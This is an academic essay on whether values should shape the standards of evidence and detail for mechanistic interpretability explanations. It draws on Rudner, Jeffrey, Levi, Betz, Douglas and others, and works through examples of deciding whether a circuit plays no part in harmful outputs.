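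They argue that this standard favours centralizing power and works against privacy and environmental sustainability. The claim "neural networks are the best method" could have been stated conditionally, as true for those who have a lot of data and computing power and care most about accuracy. People who shared the standard had little reason to mention these conditions, even though they mattered to people with small datasets.

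A defender of Weber can answer that once someone notices an assumption, researchers can add it to the list of conditions, and the longer conditional will again hold for everyone. I think this is logically correct, but it doesn't help with assumptions no one has noticed yet.

Longino's own remedy is social. People who don't share an assumption are more likely to notice it, so she considers science more objective when it has recognized places for criticism, a community that responds to criticism, shared standards, and an equal hearing for all qualified researchers. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, thinks this argument for diversity among researchers only partly succeeds. One difficulty is that a diverse group can still share a mistake. In interpretability, Longino's remedy would mean asking for criticism from people who don't build the models or the tools, such as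 people affected by a model's decisions. They may not be able to judge whether an ablation is sound, but they could notice that every experiment measured approvals and none measured unequal treatment.

### Two threats to objectivity

Räz accepts that explanations depend partly on their audience, and sees two ways they can lose objectivity. One is that the person asking has too much control over what counts as an answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this problem for van Fraassen in 1987. Without limits on the relevance relation, any true statement can explain any other. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, stipulate that only the positions of the stars and planets at his birth are relevant, and receive an astrological "explanation" made entirely of true statements about the sky.

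Questions about networks can allow fewer answers than this. Räz points out that when a person asks which small changes to their data would reverse a decision, the answer must depend on the model's decision boundary, the line between the cases it accepts and those it rejects. The person may choose how to measure a "small" change, but not where the boundary lies. Similarly, in the IOI case, a researcher can choose whether to ask about "John" or "the", but can't make a head affect the answer by declaring it relevant.

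The other threat is that the explanation isn't strictly true. Räz thinks that an explanation must be both grounded in facts and simple enough for people to grasp, and that these requirements conflict. No one could take in the full history of an output, so people leave facts out, average over them or deliberately distort them, and each distortion makes the explanation less factual.

This is a difficulty for Weber's defence, which assumes that the chosen question gets a true answer. "The model finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other" is easy to grasp, but it is an idealization. The 26 heads it describes don't fully reproduce the model's preference, and they depend on MLPs that the account leaves out. Anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same exact measurements, but people with different purposes may disagree about whether the simple sentence is close enough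 to the truth.

Räz requires at minimum that researchers label idealizations as such, but he warns that later work often omits the labels. Explaining every departure from the full account would bring back the overload that the simplification was supposed to prevent. He suggests giving non-experts a simplified account and guidance from an expert, who can explain the departures that matter for their particular goals. This would take much more work than writing one account for everyone, and the expert would have to find out what each person wants to know.

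## Whether the standard of evidence and the level of detail depend on values

Every readable account of a network leaves something out, so anyone who endorses one has to decide how much error to tolerate and how much evidence to require. Under the value-free ideal, moral aims may guide which question researchers ask, but not when they accept an answer. According to the argument from inductive risk, moral aims should guide that decision too.

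### Rudner's argument

Critics of value-freedom used to point out that scientists choose their problems according to their values, and that scientists are only human. Defenders had ready answers: choosing a problem comes before the science, and scientists should try to keep their biases out of their work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, considered these criticisms too weak and offered another:

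1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

For example, a scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the question in those terms.

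Few people dispute that evidence falls short of certainty. Douglas writes in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (2009) that there is "always a gap between the evidence and the theory". The main replies to Rudner reject other parts of his argument or try to make the gap too small to matter.

### How sure to be that a circuit is harmless

Suppose a team is deciding whether to accept the claim "this circuit plays no part in harmful outputs". If the team accepts it and it is false, developers will stop monitoring the circuit and someone may get hurt. If the team rejects it and it is true, developers will keep monitoring a harmless circuit. Rejecting the claim here means declining to rely on it, not concluding that the circuit is dangerous.

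Let the first mistake cost 99, the second cost 1, and a correct decision cost nothing. If p is the chance that the claim is false, the expected costs are

accepting: 99 × p

rejecting: 1 × (1 − p)

Accepting is cheaper only if 99p is less than 1 − p, which means that p must be below 1%. In general, the limit is

p < R / (A + R)

where A is the cost of wrongly accepting the claim and R is the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%.

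Suppose the evidence leaves a 5% chance that the claim is false. A team that considers wrongly accepting the claim 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it should reject it, while a team that considers the two errors equally bad should accept it. The teams agree on the evidence and the 5% estimate. Their values affect only whether they accept the claim, so neither team is treating a wish as evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, calls this an indirect role for values. A team that lowered its estimate from 5% to 1% because it wanted the circuit to be harmless would be giving its values a direct role, which Douglas condemns.

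### Risks taken before the final verdict

The philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", applied it to a scientist's decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists run the same kind of risk when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Toxicologists have to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms can lead to unnecessary regulation that costs industry money, while missed effects can leave the public exposed.

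Classifying the data raised the same problem. Pathologists examined one set of rat liver slides three times, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and decided by majority vote. Dioxins will tend to look safer than they are if pathologists treat every borderline case as harmless, and more dangerous than they are if pathologists treat every borderline case as cancer.

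The team studying the circuit must also make such judgments when deciding which of the model's outputs are harmful. A vague answer about how to pick a lock could be judged harmful or harmless. The team could hide from the graders which outputs came from the normal model and which came from the model with the circuit ablated, so that any strictness or leniency affects both groups alike. Douglas supports such blinding but notes that it couldn't fully work for the slides, since livers from the higher doses showed other signs of poisoning. Graders may likewise be able to recognize the ablated model's outputs by side effects of the ablation, such as clumsy sentences.

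The decision to stop looking for further components carries inductive risk too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the team has overlooked a component of the circuit that contributes to harmful outputs. Each new search would find such a component half the time and never raises a false alarm. After one search that finds nothing, the chance falls to 11%, and after further searches to 5.9%, 3.0%, 1.5% and 0.8%. If the team keeps searching until the chance of error is below its limit, the costs determine how long it searches:

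| Cost of wrongly accepting, compared with wrongly rejecting | Highest acceptable chance of error | Empty searches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 2 |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 5 |

(The table does not include the resources the searches use.) Two teams could therefore publish different lists of components for the same circuit because they disagree about how serious a mistake would be. A reader who saw only the lists might think the teams disagreed about the network.

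More data can reduce both kinds of error at once. Douglas notes that groups of 50 rats are too small to reveal a 1% increase in cancer, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Interpretability researchers can usually get more data far more cheaply. If a circuit contributes to harm on 1% of prompts, a test on 50 random prompts has about a 60% chance of missing it, while testing 459 reduces that chance to about 1%. But a larger sample helps only if the team draws it from the right prompts. If the harm occurs only on prompts with a trigger that nobody thought of, testing more ordinary prompts won't reveal it.

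### Jeffrey: report the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should say how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

In his example, tests on a sample show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free from active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys, but not to children. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive it. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor may take too great a risk, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet may throw away useful vaccine. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too strict for every less dangerous use. If the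 scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough for their patients.

A circuit explanation can have many users, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants researchers to set the threshold of evidence for accepting it. An error would have different consequences for a student who wants to understand the model and a regulator who wants to certify it, so the research team can't choose one threshold that suits both. If the team instead reports a 5% chance of error, the student can accept the explanation and the regulator can ask for more tests.

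Rudner had already considered this proposal and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. I think Jeffrey is right that uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself require a threshold. If a team considers 2% and 8% equally good estimates, it can use the average, 5%, without accepting either.

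Working out the probability that a claim is true is also difficult in practice. An ablation experiment measures the size of an effect. To turn that into a probability, researchers also need to know how probable the claim was beforehand, and they rarely have a good estimate. (The 20% in the example above is invented.) Jeffrey admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it didn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

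Douglas has two replies. The first is that people treat scientists as authorities and act on what they say, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Jeffrey could accept this and insist that reporting an honest probability is responsible. Her second reply, which is harder to answer, is that the team graded the borderline outputs and decided when to stop searching before the regulator read "5%". The regulator can apply a stricter threshold to the 5%, but can't correct for decisions that the team didn't disclose.

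### Levi: epistemic thresholds

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a position between Rudner's and Jeffrey's, that scientists do accept hypotheses but don't need moral values to decide when. He distinguished believing that a hypothesis is true from acting on it. Someone who cares only about the truth still needs a threshold of evidence, because the one sure way to avoid false beliefs is to believe nothing. But that person can set the threshold by weighing the epistemic harm of a false belief against the epistemic harm of remaining in doubt. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) examines Levi's argument in detail.

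Suppose a team considers a false belief about the circuit nine times as bad as remaining in doubt. The highest chance of error it can accept is then 10%. If the chance of error is 5%, the team can accept the claim as a contribution to knowledge and still advise developers, whose limit is 1%, to keep monitoring the circuit. These positions are consistent because the first is about what to believe and the second is about what to do.

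Hempel similarly proposed that when research has no clear practical use, scientists could judge the outcomes by how well they serve the goal of a reliable, extensive and systematic body of knowledge. Much circuit research has no clear practical use. Hardly anyone will be harmed if researchers are wrong about how GPT-2 small compares two years, so they have little reason to consult their moral values before accepting an explanation.

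The distinction is harder to maintain when researchers publish a claim that others will act on. A paper announcing that the circuit is harmless may lead developers to stop monitoring, while a belief the team keeps to itself affects no one. Levi's defenders can answer that the team should state the standard it used and warn readers not to rely on the result for safety decisions. That would be better than an unqualified claim, but if the team knows that developers will ignore the warning, it has a moral reason not to make the announcement, even if its belief is reasonable.

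### Betz: hedge until the claim is beyond reasonable doubt

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) separates two versions of the argument from inductive risk. In Rudner's version, scientists can't avoid value judgements, because the evidence doesn't settle which risks to take. Betz doubts this, since a scientist could settle an open choice by rolling a die, and it isn't clear what moral view that would express. He thinks Douglas has the stronger version, in which scientists *ought* to consult moral values because their choices have serious consequences. This is also the kind of argument needed to defeat the value-free ideal.

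Both versions assume that scientists have to make claims that might well be wrong. Betz replies that they can weaken a claim until it is practically certain. They can report a range instead of a single value, repeat the analysis with several thresholds, say that something is possible, or make the result conditional on an assumption. The team studying the circuit could write:

- "On these 459 prompts, ablating the circuit didn't change the number of outputs that our graders called harmful."
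- "With a looser definition of harm, it changed the number by three."
- "We can't rule out an effect on other kinds of prompts."

Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its guidance lists six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests a kind of statement for each. At the lowest level, scientists may say only that they know very little.

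Betz also has a political reason for preferring this approach. He argues that in a democracy, elected decision-makers should choose which risks to take, and that scientists who build their own preferences into their results make part of that choice for them.

Douglas anticipated the proposal in a passage from her 2009 book that Betz quotes. She argues that scientists who describe their uncertainty still have to decide that the description is accurate enough, and that judging an uncertainty unimportant is "always a moral judgment". Betz answers that some hedged claims are as certain as facts everyone relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. These could be wrong in principle, but no sensible decision-maker worries that they are.

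Betz seems right on this point, since nobody needs to consult their values before accepting that a program returned a particular number. The drawback of his strategy is that the safest claims are often the least useful. "We can't rule out an effect on other kinds of prompts" is true of nearly every circuit, so a developer who must soon decide whether to release a model learns almost nothing from it. Researchers who hedge more make fewer mistakes but give less guidance, so they have to decide how much to hedge.

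Other critics argue that someone still has to turn careful statements into advice. According to *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, which responds to Betz, even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's argument had faults but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, on the grounds that they have to express their results in a particular form. If a regulator requires a circuit to be rated "low", "medium" or "high" risk, for example, the team has to fit its evidence into one of those categories. It can attach the full results, but the regulator may read only the rating.

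Researchers also have limited time. Three kinds of ablation, four output measures and five cut-offs give 60 combinations to test, and someone has to choose which results appear in the summary. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to identify and report every uncertainty, and he regards value-freedom as an ideal to approach as closely as possible. This defence is good when more time would let researchers replace a judgement with a reported range. It is less helpful when they have no time left and must choose which uncertainties to leave unexplored, because the harm a mistake could do is then a sensible reason to explore one uncertainty before another.

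### A useful explanation and a true one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these ideas to interpretability, arguing that people want explanations for different purposes. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a very precise explanation, while someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may manage with a rougher one. The purpose also determines how to measure precision and how much evidence is enough. They say Vaintrob's koan, that people can interpret a network only at a given precision, follows from this, and they conclude that the ideal explanation is "inherently value-laden".

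The part about precision is correct if "ideal" means most useful. Suppose one account of a behaviour names five components and predicts the logit difference to within 20%, while another names 60 components and predicts it to within 2%. The first may be better for steering and the second for certification. But both can be true, and people with either purpose can agree on how accurate each is. The purpose also needn't be moral. A researcher with no practical aim might want the most precise explanation out of curiosity.

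The statement "These five components produce the behaviour" is confusing without a margin of error, because whether it is true depends on how much error "produce" allows. Similarly, "It's three o'clock" is true enough at 2:58 for someone meeting a friend, but not for someone launching a rocket. What such a loose statement means depends partly on people's purposes, unless the margin is stated.

People's aims also determine which measure of faithfulness they choose, but not which circuit scores higher on it. If one circuit better reproduces the model's answers and another better reproduces its probabilities, the claim that the first is more faithful is incomplete unless the measure is named.

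Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions support this separation. They count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability if it concerns the model itself instead of the larger system around it, refers to real entities, traces causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. Neither this definition nor their definition of explanatory faithfulness mentions what the explanation will be used for. A researcher can therefore ask how faithful an explanation is before asking whether it is useful. But calling it "faithful" without giving a number again requires deciding how close is close enough.

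Unlike the level of detail, the standard of evidence can change while the claim stays the same. "This circuit plays no part in harmful outputs" means the same to a student as to a regulator, but the regulator has good reason to ask for more tests. This is the part of the argument that really threatens the value-free ideal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support it mainly by observing that applications strongly influence researchers' standards. A defender of the ideal can agree that this happens and still object to it. To show that the influence is legitimate, Ayonrinde and Jaburi need the argument from inductive risk, and they do cite Douglas's book when they call the ideal undesirable.

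They also suggest comparing interpretability with climate science or public health rather than theoretical physics. The comparison fits an audit that decides whether a company may release a model, but it hardly fits an explanation of how a small model matches brackets. Even in an audit, the stakes affect whether people should rely on a claim, not whether it is true. For example, a claim with a 5% chance of being false has that chance whether it is used in a hospital or a classroom.

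### Stakes and opaque models

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that values affect what an explanation requires even when the question and the researchers' interests stay the same. On Sullivan's account, when researchers use a machine learning model to understand something in the world, such as a disease, higher stakes mean they need more outside evidence that the patterns the model has found also hold in the world, and better evidence that they have correctly described how the model makes its decisions.

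Sullivan compares two models that classify images. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles. The other tries to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers took the results as support for a theory about hormones. Sullivan argues that the second model needs stronger evidence, because people have used theories linking faces to character to justify racism and eugenics, and because gay people face discrimination. When the developers examined which parts of the images mattered, they found that the model relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle, which made its results much weaker evidence for a theory about face shape.

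The example of the two image models shows why it can be important to look inside a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes. As Sullivan notes, doctors already had good evidence that the appearance of a mole is a sign of melanoma, while the link between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. A less plausible claim needs more evidence whatever the consequences. Suppose an experiment is 20 times as likely to give a certain result if a claim is true as if it is false. That result would raise the claim's probability from 50% to about 95%, but from 5% to only about 51%. A test of the stakes alone would compare two equally plausible claims that, if they are wrong, differ in how much harm they do. The argument from inductive risk still gives a reason to demand more evidence for the claim that would do more harm, but the two image models don't independently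 support that argument.

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), Sullivan makes a related point about what an explanation should contain. A judge and a doctor each use an opaque model that takes a person's postcode into account. The doctor could reasonably explain offering extra cancer screening by saying that people in that area have a higher risk. If the judge refused someone parole because people from the same area often reoffend, the prisoner could object that the judge should consider what they themselves are likely to do, not what their neighbours do.

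Both explanations might be accurate about how the model reached its output. The judge's explanation lacks a justification for treating the prisoner that way, and whether one exists is a moral question. So Sullivan's example is good evidence that values help determine which explanation people are entitled to, but it doesn't show that values determine which components of the model produced the output.

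### Trade-offs that evidence can settle

Some choices look moral only because researchers haven't examined the alternatives closely enough. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that epistemic reasons are sometimes enough to settle how developers should balance accuracy and interpretability. Many philosophers of machine learning hold instead that developers have to trade one against the other, and that only moral values can settle how much of one to give up for the other. Grote and Buchholz say a trade-off is real only if it is impossible to have both things fully and hard to say which matters more, and either condition can fail.

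The first fails when a simple model is as accurate as a complicated one, because nobody then has to give up accuracy to get a model that people can read. COMPAS, an opaque commercial program, estimates how likely defendants in US courts are to be arrested again. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed replacing it with a few rules about age and past crimes, and reported that they were just as accurate.

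The second fails when one aim clearly matters more. For example, AlphaFold predicts protein structures, which scientists can treat as hypotheses to check in the laboratory. Grote and Buchholz argue that, as long as nobody understands how proteins fold, researchers who want good hypotheses should simply choose the most accurate model.

Their argument depends on specifying the field and the purpose first, and people may choose the purpose for moral reasons. It also doesn't remove inductive risk. A court that replaces COMPAS with Rudin's rules still has to decide how high a risk of rearrest justifies keeping someone in prison. That decision depends on how the court weighs harm to future victims against years in prison for people who would not have reoffended.

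Better evidence can still lead teams to the same decision when they disagree about how bad each kind of error is. When a claim about a circuit has a 5% chance of being wrong, a team that tolerates up to a 50% chance of error accepts it, and a team that tolerates only 1% rejects it. If each search found a missed component 90% of the time instead of half the time, two empty searches would lower the original 20% chance of error to about 0.25%, and both teams would accept the claim. A third team that considered a wrongful acceptance 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful rejection would tolerate only a 0.01% chance of error, so it would want to keep searching.
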